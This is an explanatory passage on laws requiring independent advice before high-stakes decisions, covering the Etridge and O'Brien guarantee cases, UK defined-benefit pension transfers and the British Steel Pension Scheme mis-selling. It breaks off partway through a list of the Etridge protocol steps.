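# Mandated independent advice before high-stakes personal decisions

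## Why the law makes people take advice before they decide

Mandated advice is advice that a legal or institutional rule requires a person to get from an outsider before a decision can take effect. Legislatures, courts and regulators have applied these rules to decisions such as giving up a guaranteed pension, pledging a home for another person's debt, signing a prenuptial agreement, having surgery and ending one's life with a doctor's help. Often the person is dealing with a stronger party, one that has more knowledge, skill or power and gains if the person goes ahead, such as a lender or a financial adviser who earns a fee only on completion. The person usually remains free to decide after receiving the advice.

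In January 1991 Mrs Coleman went with her husband to a law firm in north London. He wanted a bank loan to buy two commercial properties and a half-share in an apartment building in Brooklyn. The bank required a charge over the couple's jointly owned home, which would let it sell the house if he did not repay. An employee of the firm asked Mr Coleman whether he had explained the documents to his wife, but explained nothing to her himself. The employee then signed a statement that she had understood their full effect and had signed of her own free will. The meeting lasted a few minutes. The investments failed and the bank went to court for the house. Her case reached the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, as one of eight appeals in *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001). She lost because the bank had been entitled to believe the signed statement.

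Suppose Mrs Coleman had instead been required to spend an hour alone with her own lawyer. She testified that she might have refused to sign if someone had explained the charge to her. Lord Scott, one of the judges, doubted it. By her own account, she felt bound to defer to her husband about family money, and understanding the document better would not have changed that. In Lord Scott's view, she needed someone independent of her husband to impress on her that she should not sign unless she truly wanted to.

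### Misunderstanding, pressure and skilled persuasion

Lord Scott's doubt points to a general difficulty with mandated advice, which may address any of three problems. The person may not understand the decision, they may be under pressure to make it, or someone more skilled may be arguing them into it. An adviser who deals well with one of these problems may do nothing about the others.

Misunderstanding is the easiest problem for advice to correct. Another wife in the *Etridge* appeals, Mrs Moore, said in her written defence that her husband had described a £300,000 mortgage transaction as "risk free" and had got her to sign a blank application form. No trial had yet tested her account. If it was true, a competent lawyer could have quickly corrected her by explaining that the lender could take the house. Without relying on any measurement, Lord Bingham expected the minimum steps in the judgment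 to eliminate, or virtually eliminate, the risk that a husband misleads his wife about the facts, and to reduce but not eliminate the risk of coercion.

Mrs Bennett's case shows how being pressured differs from failing to understand a risk. According to Estates Gazette's report of *Bank of Scotland v Bennett and another*, she at first insisted that the family home must not secure any loans to the company her husband was buying. She later signed a guarantee of the company's debts and a charge over the house. The trial judge found that her husband had obtained her signatures by "moral blackmail amounting to coercion and victimisation". Another explanation of the risk would have added little, since she had already seen it and objected.

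The legal name for this wrong is undue influence, which English courts define by how one person obtained another's consent. Lord Nicholls, who gave the leading opinion in *Etridge*, described influence as undue whenever a court cannot fairly treat the resulting consent as an expression of the person's free will, and he thought no more precise definition was possible. The two broad forms of undue influence are open pressure, such as unlawful threats, and the abuse of a relationship in which one person trusts or depends on another. The second form may involve no threat and hardly any argument, because the trusting person is already inclined to agree.

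Anyone who alleges undue influence has to prove it. But if a woman shows that she relied on her husband in financial matters and that the transaction calls for an explanation, the other side will normally have to produce evidence that nothing improper happened. For some relationships, including doctor and patient or solicitor and client, courts presume that one side had influence over the other and hear no evidence to the contrary. Marriage is not one of these relationships, because husbands and wives ordinarily give each other large benefits. Outside advice is evidence that the person acted freely, but it is not conclusive. Lord Nicholls said that a person may understand a transaction fully and still be acting under another's undue influence. Whether the advice had what he called an "emancipating effect" depends on the facts.

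Skilled persuasion is harder for the law to deal with, because the person ends up wanting the deal. In *Hall v Hall* (1868), the judge accepted appeals to affection, gratitude or pity as legitimate but condemned pressure that overpowers the will "without convincing the judgement". Sir James Hannen similarly said in *Wingrove v Wingrove* (1885) that a gift stands if the person really came to intend it, even if an observer would condemn what led them to do so. Both cases concern wills, where undue influence requires coercion, a narrower test than the one for contracts and lifetime gifts. In 2025 the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, recommended that courts should be able to infer undue influence over a will from reasonable grounds for suspicion.

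A contract can be set aside for abuse of trust as well as coercion, so a trusted persuader has less latitude than a stranger. Even so, Lord Nicholls warned judges not to be too quick to treat a husband's hopeful forecasts for his business as misstatements. Mrs Gill, one of the wives in the *Etridge* appeals, had been enthusiastic about the garage her husband was buying, and Lord Scott considered a finding of undue influence in her case "unthinkable".

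Someone who has been talked into a decision may still pass any test of understanding. She can list the risks and answer each one, because the persuader supplied the answers. An adviser who only explains the documents leaves those answers unchallenged. To challenge them, the adviser would have to know the business well enough to argue back, and would probably have only an hour, while the persuader has had weeks and will talk to her again that evening. This mismatch gets worse as the persuader gets more skilled, and persuasive AI systems could make it much worse.

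### What lawmakers could do instead

Advice sits among several other ways of protecting people from bad decisions, and each involves a different assumption about the person.

| Measure | Assumption about the person |
|---|---|
| Disclosure document | Will read the information and can use it unaided |
| Cooling-off period | Will judge better after some time away from the stronger party |
| Mandated advice | Can decide well after hearing from someone outside the deal |
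| Approval by a court or official | Cannot safely make this decision alone, even with advice |
| Ban | Would so rarely gain from the deal that the choice is not worth keeping |

Disclosure costs little, but its value is disputed. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (The Regulatory Review, 2015), the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that decades of simplifying the documents have brought little progress, and that people's biases are so unpredictable that a form designed to correct one can set off another. They see more promise in intermediaries who digest the information and give advice, and regard them as a substitute for disclosure, provided that they are "present and reliable". Mrs Coleman's case illustrates why that condition is important, since she had an intermediary in the room.

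*Defending Disclosure*, in The Regulatory Review, objects that the case against disclosure leaves out many situations in which disclosure does seem to work. *Mistaking the Symptom for the Disease* (2015), in the same outlet, agrees that disclosure often fails but blames governments for failing to regulate markets effectively and letting firms use disclosure to take advantage of consumers. On that view, requiring advice instead of disclosure would still leave the harmful product on sale. Lord Nicholls thought disclosure alone was not enough for wives guaranteeing their husbands' debts, who needed a full and clear explanation of the risks.

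Australian banks combine several of these measures. Under Commonwealth Bank's *Banking Code of Practice*, a bank taking a guarantee from an ordinary individual supplies a warning notice and the loan documents, takes steps to arrange a discussion without the borrower present, and waits until the third day before accepting the guarantee. The bank does not have to arrange the discussion or wait if the guarantor or her lawyer confirms that she has received independent legal advice. It is not obvious that advice should replace the wait, because a lawyer's explanation does not give a person time to think the decision over. Mrs Gill had seen a solicitor, separately from her husband, and still complained in court of having been rushed.

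Lord Nicholls conceded that only a ban on these guarantees could ensure that no wife signs one because her husband has misled her or put improper pressure on her. He did not want a ban, because couples would lose the freedom to raise money on their own homes, and second mortgages were a significant source of capital for new small businesses. Firms with fewer than ten employees made up about 95 per cent of all businesses in the country and provided nearly a third of employment. By his account, only a minority of wives needed protection, but a ban would have restricted everyone else as well.

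Alberta, Canada, requires something close to official approval for most guarantees. Under its Guarantees Acknowledgment Act, which dates from 1939, they have no effect unless the guarantor appears before a lawyer, who must examine her and certify that she understands the document. But Weary (2025) points out in *That Must Be a Nice Document to Have* that the Act does not require independent legal advice. The lawyer only has to be satisfied that she understands. A guarantor who understands perfectly but is afraid of her husband could meet that standard. A court with power to judge the merits of the deal could in principle identify such a case, but it could also stop a guarantor who had freely chosen to sign.

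### Five design questions

Two rules that require "independent advice" can work very differently in practice, mostly because their makers gave different answers to five questions.

1. What triggers the duty? A rule can cover every transaction of a given type, or it can leave someone to judge which ones look suspicious. In the UK Supreme Court's *Waller-Edwards (Appellant) v One Savings Bank Plc (Respondent)* (2025), a couple took out a £384,000 mortgage, and the bank knew that £39,500 of it, about a tenth, would pay off the man's own debts. The Court of Appeal had looked at the loan as a whole and found that the bank had no duty to take precautions. The Supreme Court preferred a bright line, under which the duty arises whenever more than a trivial part of a joint loan goes to one borrower's debts. Lenders can apply that test easily, though it will also catch many couples who need no help.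 It attaches to the mortgage, however, and the woman had earlier let her partner persuade her to exchange a mortgage-free home and her savings for a property he was building.

2. Who chooses the adviser? Mr Coleman gave the bank the name of the law firm and made the appointment himself.

3. Who pays? Whoever pays has a reason to want the advice cheap, and may have a reason to want it favourable. Lord Nicholls allowed a wife's solicitor to act for her husband as well, partly because a separate solicitor would cost the husband more.

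4. What must the adviser do? To explain is to set out what the decision involves. To recommend is to say whether the person should go ahead. An adviser certifies by signing a statement on which the stronger party can then rely, and one with a veto can stop the transaction. In *Etridge* the Court of Appeal had wanted solicitors to satisfy themselves that the wife was free from improper influence, and to refuse to continue if they were not satisfied. The House of Lords thought that this went much too far. A solicitor should tell a wife if the deal is against her interests, but the choice is hers, except where someone is very obviously doing her a grievous wrong. Lord Nicholls relied on a judgment of 1911 in which the court distinguished independent advice from "independent and competent approval".

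5. What follows if the person ignores the advice? Usually she can go ahead, and she will then find it harder to escape the deal than if she had never seen an adviser, because the certificate answers her later complaint. Alberta's courts have disagreed about whether a certificate prevents a guarantor from arguing that she did not know what she was signing. Weary contends that the wording of the Act does not support so drastic a result.

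### Why the effects are hard to measure

Where advice is voluntary, comparing people who received it with people who did not won't reliably show whether it helps, because the two groups differ from the start. People who go to an adviser may be more cautious, richer, or already uneasy about the deal. If fewer of them go through with it, their caution may be the whole explanation. Making advice compulsory removes that problem but leaves no unadvised group for comparison. Researchers can compare the years before and after the rule, but interest rates, house prices and much else will also have changed. Assigning advice at random would give a clearer answer, but legislators seldom introduce a law that way.

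A rule requiring advice also affects people who never see an adviser. Suppose that before the rule, husbands and banks ask 100 wives to sign guarantees; 10 refuse and 90 sign. After the rule, husbands and banks drop the 20 weakest proposals because they know a solicitor will look at them. They ask 80 wives, of whom 4 refuse and 76 sign. Fourteen fewer wives have pledged their homes, even though the refusal rate has halved from 10 per cent to 5 per cent. Someone who counted only refusals would think the rule useless or harmful. Professionals may also change what they recommend because they know a second person will review it, which researchers call the sentinel effect. But sellers can undermine the rule by coaching customers before the appointment or by pushing harder once a certificate protects the seller.

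A researcher also cannot simply count refusals as successes and signatures as failures, because some wives have good reasons to back a risky business. The researcher would want to know how many people signed under a false belief or against their will, but Lord Nicholls thought that, before a wife signs, no one could investigate what passes between her and her husband at home. Court records are of limited help. Cases like these reach a judge after the borrower has defaulted, so the guarantees that turned out well are missing, and the witnesses are trying to keep their houses when they describe what they would have done. Mrs Gill was certain that with more time and her own solicitor she would never have signed. Mrs Coleman and Lord Scott disagreed about what a proper explanation would have led her to do, and the evidence could not settle it.

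## Giving up a defined-benefit pension in the UK

Since April 2015, anyone in Great Britain who wants to exchange a defined-benefit pension worth more than £30,000 for a pot of money has had to take professional advice first. A defined-benefit pension is a workplace pension that promises a set income for life, so the employer's scheme, not the member, carries the investment risk. Few kinds of mandated advice are so well documented, because the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial advisers, later reviewed the advice in their files. In the best-known case, the British Steel Pension Scheme, it judged nearly half of the advice unsuitable.

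### What the member gives up and receives

A defined-benefit scheme pays a member an income for life, based on salary and years of service, and usually pays a pension to a dependant afterwards. A member who transfers out gives this up. In return, the scheme pays a lump sum, known as the transfer value, into a defined-contribution pension, a personal pot of investments. The pot may grow, but the member bears the risk that it will shrink or run out.

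Suppose a member is due £14,000 a year from the age of 65, and the scheme offers a transfer value of £350,000, or 25 years' worth of pension. Ignoring investment returns, inflation and tax, if she transfers and draws £14,000 a year, the pot will be empty when she is 90, but the scheme would have kept paying. If she dies at 70, there will be £280,000 left for her family.

Before 2015, people usually spent most of a defined-contribution pension pot on an annuity, an insurance product that pays an income for life. Members of defined-benefit schemes therefore had little reason to transfer out, since they would often end up with another fixed income. From April 2015, reforms known as the pension freedoms let people aged 55 and over take money from a defined-contribution pot more or less as they wished. Members of defined-benefit schemes could use these freedoms only by transferring out.

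*DB to DC transfers and conversions* (2015), guidance for trustees from The Pensions Regulator, which supervises workplace schemes, advises that most members of defined-benefit schemes are likely to be better off staying. It says a transfer value is unlikely to provide benefits equal to those given up, but accepts that some members have good reasons to leave. Someone who does not expect to live long, for example, gains little from an income guaranteed for life.

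### Section 48 step by step

Parliament let people transfer but required them to get advice first. Section 48 of the *Pension Schemes Act 2015* requires the scheme's trustees to check that the member has received "appropriate independent advice" before they pay the money out. The details are in the *Pension Schemes Act 2015 (Transitional Provisions and Appropriate Independent Advice) Regulations 2015*.

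1. The member asks the trustees for a transfer value, or asks how to transfer. Within a month the trustees explain in writing that they will need proof of advice.
2. The trustees value the benefits. If the transfer value is £30,000 or less, the member can go ahead without advice, although the trustees must still recommend it.
3. Above £30,000, the member goes to an adviser whom the FCA has authorised to advise on pension transfers.
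4. The adviser signs a statement that the member has received advice specific to this type of transaction. It also confirms the adviser's permission and gives the firm's reference number, the member's name and the name of the scheme. The member has three months from the date of the transfer quotation to get it to the trustees.
5. The trustees look the firm up on the FCA's public register and, if it has the right permission, make the transfer.

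Members must take advice but do not have to follow it. The signed statement does not have to include the adviser's recommendation, so a member advised to stay hands over the same statement as one advised to leave. The Pensions Regulator tells trustees not to ask for a copy of the advice, enquire about its substance or second-guess the member's choice.

A transfer also remains valid if the check was missed, though trustees who failed to take reasonable steps to carry it out can face a civil penalty. In Alberta, by contrast, a guarantee has no effect without its certificate.

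Section 48 requires less independence than the term "authorised independent adviser" might suggest. Under the Act, such an adviser must have FCA permission for a specified activity and meet any further requirements that ministers set to ensure independence. The regulation that completes the definition specifies only the activity, which is advising on the conversion or transfer of pension benefits. It sets no conditions on how the adviser is paid or who referred the client.

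### The presumption against transfer and the adviser's fee

Advisers must do more under FCA rules than under section 48. The FCA (2026) said in a reply to its critics that, since 2007, a firm has had to presume that a transfer is unsuitable unless it can clearly demonstrate that leaving is in the client's best interests. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the British Steel Pension Scheme* (2022), the FCA proposed removing this presumption in June 2017, as the steelworkers' scheme was being broken up, and did not decide to keep it until March 2018.

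An insistent client is one who wants to do something other than what the adviser recommended, such as leaving the scheme, and asks the adviser to arrange it anyway. Section 48 doesn't prevent this, because the client has taken advice and the adviser can truthfully confirm it. Some of these clients will know their own circumstances better than the adviser does. But an adviser who wants the business could recommend staying, put the recommendation on file and then process the client as insistent. The FCA's *Defined benefit pension transfers*, a page for firms, tells applicants for transfer permissions to disclose how many past clients went on to transfer, particularly among insistent ones.

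If an adviser might want the client to leave the scheme, the reason was usually the fee. Until October 2020 many firms used contingent charging, in which the adviser is paid only if the client goes ahead with the transfer. With a 3 per cent fee on a transfer value of £350,000, the adviser would receive £10,500 if the client left and nothing for the hours spent on the case if the client stayed.

The effect grows with the number of clients. Suppose an adviser has ten clients with £350,000 each, three of whom have good reasons to leave. An adviser who recommends a transfer only to those three earns £31,500, while one who persuades eight to leave earns £84,000. Both advisers are supposed to start by assuming that the client should stay, but the first earns £52,500 less for doing so.

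Contingent charging did make advice affordable for people with little cash, because clients who stayed in their pension paid nothing. To earn the same £31,500 from a flat fee, the first adviser would have to charge all ten clients £3,150, including the seven who would only be told to keep their pension. The FCA took so long to act partly because it worried that some people would go without advice if they had to pay for it whatever the outcome.

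### British Steel

In March 2016 Tata Steel UK, which sponsored the British Steel Pension Scheme, announced that it was considering restructuring or selling its UK business. It had lost £2 billion in five years. The scheme had about 130,000 members, £13.3 billion of assets and liabilities of around £14 billion. In August 2017 The Pensions Regulator approved a plan to separate the company from the scheme, because the company would otherwise have become insolvent.

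In an exercise called Time to Choose, members had from October until 22 December 2017 to decide whether to move to a new scheme with lower future increases or stay in the old one. The old scheme was expected to enter the Pension Protection Fund, a safety net that typically pays somewhat less than the original pension. About 44,000 members who had stopped building up benefits but had not started drawing them could also transfer out. The scheme advised them to submit their transfer paperwork by 16 February 2018.

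Many members of the British Steel scheme no longer trusted the company. Some had lost favourable early-retirement terms when the scheme closed to further accrual in April 2017, and rumours were going round that the Pension Protection Fund would be a disaster. Transfer values had also grown because the trustees moved to a less risky investment strategy that month, and a scheme that expects lower returns needs more cash today to meet the same promise. For example, a payment of £100,000 due in 20 years costs about £45,600 now if investments earn 4 per cent a year, but about £55,400 if they earn 3 per cent. The average British Steel transfer value was £365,000, and some exceeded £1 million.

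Consumer representatives told the National Audit Office that salespeople had approached some steelworkers outside their workplace, sometimes offering a free meal. According to the FCA's evidence, introducers, who pass potential customers to an adviser, were involved in 30 per cent of the transfers. In eight cases, all involving the same advice firm, the introducer had no FCA authorisation, which the rules allowed.

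One steelworker, whom the National Audit Office calls John, had worked for the company for 38 years and had a pension worth £600,000. In June 2017 an adviser offered him rugby tickets and a night away if he agreed to transfer. The adviser did not ask about his finances, family or retirement plans, and guaranteed that the new pension would not lose money. John signed after two 20-minute meetings. By 2020 his pension had fallen by £80,000. He had formally met the section 48 requirement to take advice from an authorised adviser before transferring.

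In the ten years to March 2017, an average of 166 members a year transferred out. From April 2017, a total of 7,834 did, about 18 per cent of those eligible, and they took £2.8 billion with them. The FCA estimates that 95 per cent of those who transferred had received advice from an authorised firm, and that 79 per cent of all members who took advice then transferred out.

The advice requirement may even have made other organisations less watchful. The Pensions Regulator, the steelworkers' union Community and the scheme's administrators all told the National Audit Office that they had not anticipated so many transfers and had expected safeguards such as compulsory advice to prevent harm. In December 2017 the trustees, with the regulators' help, sent a joint letter to about 12,000 members who had asked for a transfer quotation. It warned that leaving was wrong for most people and reminded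 them that they had to take advice. It described the risks of investment scams but did not mention that the advice itself might be bad.

When the trade union Community surveyed its members that month, 263 of the 288 who answered the question believed that their adviser had acted in their best interests. The sample was not representative because it included only union members who chose to reply. Even so, clients' trust in their advisers was evidently a poor guide to the quality of the advice.

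### How much of the advice was unsuitable

The FCA measured the quality of the advice by reading files. Its reviewers looked at the information the adviser had gathered, the calculations and the recommendation, and asked whether the transfer was in the client's best interests. They classed the advice as suitable, unsuitable or, if the file lacked the information needed to decide, unclear.

| Result of the FCA's file review | British Steel (192 files) | Wider market (377 files) |
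|---|---|---|
| Suitable | 21% | 55% |
| Unclear | 32% | 28% |
| Unsuitable | 47% | 17% |

The 192 British Steel files came from 28 of the roughly 369 firms that had advised members. Even a random sample of that size from all the transfers would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. The National Audit Office does not explain how the FCA chose the firms or whether it weighted the results. The FCA had deliberately concentrated on high-risk firms in its earlier reviews of the market, and if it did so here, 47 per cent could be an overestimate.

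The unclear files, by contrast, could raise the figure. If all of them involved bad advice, the true figure would be 79 per cent. If they divided in the same proportions as the files that the reviewers could judge, it would be 69 per cent. Neither assumption is safe, because a client with a badly kept file may still have had good reason to leave. But an adviser who had never asked about a client's health, debts or other income would have had no basis for overcoming the presumption against transfer, so large gaps in a file are some evidence of bad advice.

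The FCA, which reviewed further files in 2021 while deciding whether to set up a compensation scheme, now puts the unsuitable share at 46 per cent of all transfers. The Complaints Commissioner (2026), an independent official who investigates complaints against the UK's financial regulators, quotes this figure without the calculation behind it. The report also gives the FCA's count as of September 2024, in which 3,958 of about 7,700 people who transferred after taking advice (51 per cent) had received unsuitable advice.

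In its 2026 reply to the Commissioner, the FCA said that over half of the advice, 54 per cent, was suitable. That figure is everything outside the 46 per cent estimated to be unsuitable. Unless the later reviews resolved all the unclear files, it includes cases where the advice's suitability was unclear. In the original sample, the FCA could confirm only 21 per cent as suitable.

All these figures concern people who transferred. An adviser can also make the opposite mistake, by telling someone with a short life expectancy to stay in the scheme, but a review of completed transfers does not cover those cases.

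### Losses and redress

Some people who received unsuitable advice lost no money because their new investments did well. The best figures on losses come from the Financial Services Compensation Scheme, which compensates customers of failed firms. Its early-2022 figures cover 670 British Steel claims, with an average loss of £82,600 and individual losses ranging from nothing to £489,000. These claimants had all used firms that later collapsed, so the average may not hold for customers of other firms.

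Many of them did not get their losses back in full. The compensation scheme could pay at most £50,000 if the firm failed before April 2019, and £85,000 if it failed later. The loss was above the limit in 45 per cent of the claims it upheld. The shortfall came to £18 million across 263 people, or about £68,000 each on average. If the firm was still trading, the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between firms and customers, could award up to £160,000 for advice given at that time. Some claimants also lost part of their award to the claims companies and lawyers who represented them.

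Compensation therefore depended heavily on whether the adviser's firm survived, and often it did not. Advisers must carry professional indemnity insurance, but these policies cover complaints made during the policy year rather than advice given during it. After the British Steel case, insurers raised their prices sharply, and some excluded advice on British Steel pensions. A member who waited before complaining could find that the firm was no longer insured or had closed.

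By early 2022, only a quarter of the steelworkers who had been advised to transfer had complained to the ombudsman or the compensation scheme. People interviewed by the National Audit Office suggested that some steelworkers knew their advisers personally and did not want to accuse them, while others blamed themselves or did not want to face the possibility that they had lost money.

Until February 2023, the FCA relied on individual complaints. It then brought in a compulsory redress scheme that required firms to review their own advice to British Steel members and compensate those they had wrongly advised to leave. The firm compared the member's current pot with the price of an annuity that would replace the lost pension, and paid any shortfall. For a member with a pot of £330,000, the firm owed £70,000 if the annuity cost £400,000. But annuities became much cheaper as interest rates rose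 in 2022. If the price fell to £320,000 and the pot held its value, the firm owed nothing.

By September 2024, 1,870 former members had received compensation offers worth £106 million in total, about £57,000 each. Another 1,744 had received unsuitable advice but got no offer because, on the FCA's calculation, they had not lost out. Some complainants suspected firms of delaying the calculation until prices had fallen. The ombudsman told the FCA that it had no evidence of this, although the Complaints Commissioner saw evidence that some firms took an inordinate time without giving a valid reason.

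The FCA aimed to put people back, as far as possible, in the position they would have been in with proper advice. Its method comes close for a 60-year-old who could buy the annuity on the day the money arrived. A 45-year-old usually cannot buy one, and has to keep the money invested and hope it will be enough at retirement. The Commissioner concluded that the scheme should not have been described as restoring members to their former position, because cash could not replace a guaranteed income. Complainants had argued for annuities bought in bulk, but the Commissioner could not establish that the FCA had unreasonably refused a sufficiently developed alternative.

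### Why the advice failed

The most obvious cause, advisers' fees, may explain why mistakes tended to favour leaving, but it can't by itself explain why advice to British Steel members was so much worse than advice elsewhere. Most of the advisers were paid only if the member left, and nearly four in five of the members they advised did leave, despite a rule that presumed most should stay. But this contingent charging was common across the whole market, where the FCA found 17 per cent of advice unsuitable, compared with 47 per cent for British Steel.

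The FCA banned contingent charging from 1 October 2020, and the results give another way to test the effect of fees. Firms must now charge the same whether they recommend leaving or staying, except for clients in serious ill health or serious financial hardship. The reforms also introduced abridged advice, a shorter and cheaper service in which the adviser can recommend staying or say that only full advice can settle the question, but cannot recommend a transfer. The National Audit Office published figures for the whole UK market that include the first year of the ban.

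| Year to September | Advised to transfer | Advised not to transfer | Share advised to transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 22,076 | 12,570 | 64% |
| 2017 | 62,694 | 23,860 | 72% |
| 2018 | 70,761 | 31,631 | 69% |
| 2019 | 32,213 | 23,900 | 57% |
| 2020 | 31,132 | 22,343 | 58% |
| 2021 (first year of the ban) | 20,155 | 11,979 | 63% |

The number of people advised to transfer fell by about a third in the first year of the ban on contingent charging, but it had already more than halved between 2018 and 2019, when the practice was still legal. The share advised to transfer rose after the ban. If fees were the main cause of bad recommendations, one would expect it to have fallen.

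This is weaker evidence against the fee explanation than it looks. When people have to pay for advice whether or not the adviser recommends a transfer, those who are merely curious may stay away, and abridged advice may lead some others to stop before they reach a full recommendation. The remaining clients could have better reasons to transfer than the clients of 2018. The figures also don't show whether the recommendations were suitable. The only firm conclusions are that far fewer people were leaving their schemes on an adviser's recommendation, and that the ban was at most one of the causes.

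The number of firms with permission to advise on transfers also fell, from 3,068 in 2018 to 2,411 in 2020 and 1,160 in 2022, so a person with a good case for leaving now has more trouble finding an adviser to confirm it. The decline began before the ban and was probably due in large part to the cost of insurance. Premiums had risen from between 1 and 1.5 per cent of a firm's turnover to between 3 and 6 per cent by 2021.

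Inexperience contributed to the poor advice at British Steel. Of the 369 firms, 235 advised on fewer than ten of the transfers each, and the FCA told the National Audit Office that many had little experience handling large numbers of transfers. Some used standard templates to save time and did not collect enough information about the client. But an adviser who was only incompetent would be expected to make mistakes in both directions, including telling some people to stay who should have transferred. Advisers had more reason to avoid that mistake, because it could lose them a fee.

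The deadline helps explain why British Steel stood out. Demand in the steel towns rose very quickly, and neither members nor advisers had long to understand the options. But the deadline does not explain everything. John signed after two short meetings, the first in June 2017, four months before Time to Choose began. The rest of the market had no such deadline, and more than a sixth of its advice was still unsuitable.

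Many members also came to advisers already wanting to get their money away from Tata Steel, and the FCA found that advisers gave too much weight to this wish and too little to the income members would need in retirement. An adviser who gave good advice would often have had to talk a frightened client out of transferring as a deadline approached, and lose the fee by doing so, which only an unusually conscientious adviser would have kept doing month after month.

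### Was the regulator behind the curve?

Supervision might have made up for these weaknesses, but in March 2026 the Complaints Commissioner found that the FCA had been "consistently behind the curve" in anticipating, preventing and responding to the bad advice. The Commissioner, who was responding to complaints from 189 former members, accepted that the advisers were the main cause of the losses but held that the FCA had contributed to the harm.

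Much of the evidence came from the FCA itself. In 2014 it reviewed transfers that employers had encouraged with extra payments and found a third of the advice unsuitable. In an internal assessment in April 2015, it predicted that the pension freedoms would lead to more transfers and more harm. Its first two rounds of file reviews, between October 2015 and July 2017, together found 17 per cent of advice unsuitable and another 36 per cent unclear, according to its letter rejecting the complaints (FCA, 2024). Elsewhere in the pensions market, about 90 per cent of advice was suitable. But the reviews covered only 13 firms, and the FCA did not know how many defined-benefit transfers each firm was handling. Only five of the 369 firms that advised steelworkers were large enough to have regular contact with the FCA.

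The FCA rejected the finding on the day the report came out. It argued that it should be judged on whether it had acted reasonably given what it knew at the time, and that the presumption against transfer was already in place to protect members. It said it had moved within days of receiving its first usable intelligence in November 2017. It also said it could not have banned contingent charging at once, because a major rule change requires consultation and a cost-benefit analysis, and a sudden ban might have left steelworkers unable to get advice at all. It conceded that organisations had shared information poorly.

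The argument about the ban on contingent charging is persuasive for the autumn of 2017. A member whose adviser withdrew in November might not have found another before February, and could not have transferred without advice, even for good reasons. The argument is less persuasive for the two years before that, or for the nearly three years afterwards. A parliamentary committee identified contingent charging as a key driver of poor advice in February 2018, and the ban took effect 32 months later.

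The charge of hindsight is harder to sustain. The Complaints Commissioner answers in the *Summary of the Final Report* that the findings rest on documents the FCA had at the time, and that the FCA has given no specific example of hindsight. The Commissioner also suggested that the FCA could have written to every firm with permission to advise on transfers. This would have taken few resources, because the FCA already had a list of those firms and didn't need to know which were advising steelworkers. It did write to them on 16 January 2018, more than three weeks after Time to Choose had closed.

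It is less clear that an earlier letter would have achieved much. The FCA had already reminded firms of its expectations in January 2017, and in October it reported that some had not heeded earlier warnings. Checking recommendations before the money moved would probably have done more, but would have required many more staff or a different law. The FCA has not changed its position, and according to the Complaints Commissioner's *FAQs BSPS*, it declined a request to reconsider its rejection of the complaints.

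### The rules in 2026

The Pensions Regulator's online guidance in May 2026 gave the advice threshold as £30,000, the same as in 2015. Most of the changes since British Steel concern the adviser. Transfer specialists now need a full investment adviser's qualification as well as their specialist one, and since October 2020 firms have had to report their defined-benefit transfer business to the FCA twice a year. The FCA also examines the past conduct of anyone applying to enter the market and watches for advisers trying to escape old claims by setting up new firms.

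The trustees' role has hardly changed. They still verify that an authorised person gave advice, without asking what the advice was. If John went through the procedure today, his adviser would probably be better qualified and would charge the same fee whether he left or stayed. But if that adviser still told him to leave after two short meetings, the trustees' check under section 48 would not reveal it.

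## Guaranteeing a partner's debts

English banks insist that a wife see a solicitor before she pledges the family home for her husband's debts, because a court may otherwise refuse to let them take the house. No statute requires this, whereas pension trustees must ask for proof of advice under an Act of Parliament. Two House of Lords decisions created the banks' risk and set out how to avoid it: *Barclays Bank v O'Brien* in 1993, and *Etridge*, the 2001 judgment in which Mrs Coleman lost her appeal.

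### How a husband's wrong can cost a bank its security

Mr O'Brien wanted a bank loan and persuaded his wife to charge her share of their home. According to Estates Gazette's *Barclays Bank plc v OBrien and another*, he told her that the charge covered only £60,000 and would last a few weeks, but it secured a much larger sum. The company failed and the bank tried to recover its money. Greer (2017), in *Barclays Bank v O'Brien*, notes that appellate courts had faced the same issue at least 11 times in the previous eight years.

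The bank had not lied to Mrs O'Brien. Normally a party to a contract can rely on the other side's signature, even if a third person obtained it by lies or pressure, unless they knew of the lies or pressure. If a man bullies his brother into buying a car from a dealer who knows nothing of the bullying, the sale stands. A wife could bring a claim against her husband, but that seldom helped her. As Lord Scott observed in *Etridge*, by the time the bank tried to take the house, the couple were usually on the same side, trying to save it.

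Lord Browne-Wilkinson, who gave the leading speech in *O'Brien*, therefore made the bank's rights depend on what it ought to have known. A wife who guarantees her husband's debts takes on a liability and gets nothing directly in return, and there is a substantial risk that he has misled or pressured her. A bank offered such a guarantee is "put on inquiry". If it then fails to take reasonable steps, and the husband did mislead or pressure his wife, the court treats the bank as if it had known, which lawyers call constructive notice. Mrs O'Brien won on this basis.

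Mee (1995), in *Undue influence, misrepresentation and the doctrine of notice*, objected that this was not an orthodox use of constructive notice and that the approach had serious problems. In *Etridge*, Lord Nicholls largely accepted that the use was unorthodox. Constructive notice usually means that someone would have discovered a fact by asking, but a bank that is "on inquiry" doesn't have to ask anything. The steps it takes are meant to make undue influence or misrepresentation less likely, not to find out whether either has happened.

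Lord Hobhouse, another of the judges, reduced the scheme to three questions:

1. Did the husband exert undue influence?
2. Was the bank on inquiry?
3. If so, did it take reasonable steps?

A wife who fails on the first question loses even if the bank was careless. Mrs Etridge lost this way because the trial judge found that her husband had not unduly influenced her. A bank that takes the right steps will normally keep its security even if the husband coerced his wife.

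After *O'Brien*, the courts expected a bank to see the wife privately, tell her how much she might owe and urge her to get legal advice. Banks would not hold these meetings because they feared later arguments about what the manager had promised, such as continued support for the business. Instead, they asked solicitors to confirm that they had explained the documents, but the solicitors sometimes did very little. Mrs Wallace, one of the *Etridge* appellants, said she spent three or four minutes at most with the bank's own solicitor. In Mrs Harris's case, the bank took about nine months to notice that her husband's solicitors had never confirmed that she had received independent advice. When the bank asked them, a partner said she probably had not. Lawyers for the wives called the system a charade and said the banks knew it was one.

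### The *Etridge* protocol

The House of Lords responded with the following steps for banks, set out in Lord Nicholls's speech and now known as the *Etridge* protocol.

1. The bank checks whether it is on inquiry. It is whenever the guarantor's relationship with the borrower is not commercial. That includes husbands who guarantee their wives' debts, unmarried couples (whether or not they live together), and parents and children. It also includes a wife who guarantees the debts of a company in which she holds shares or is a director. Lord Nicholls drew on the case of Miss Burch, a junior employee who gave an unlimited guarantee of her employer's overdraft and a charge over her flat. A joint loan does not count unless the bank knows that the money is for one partner's purposes.
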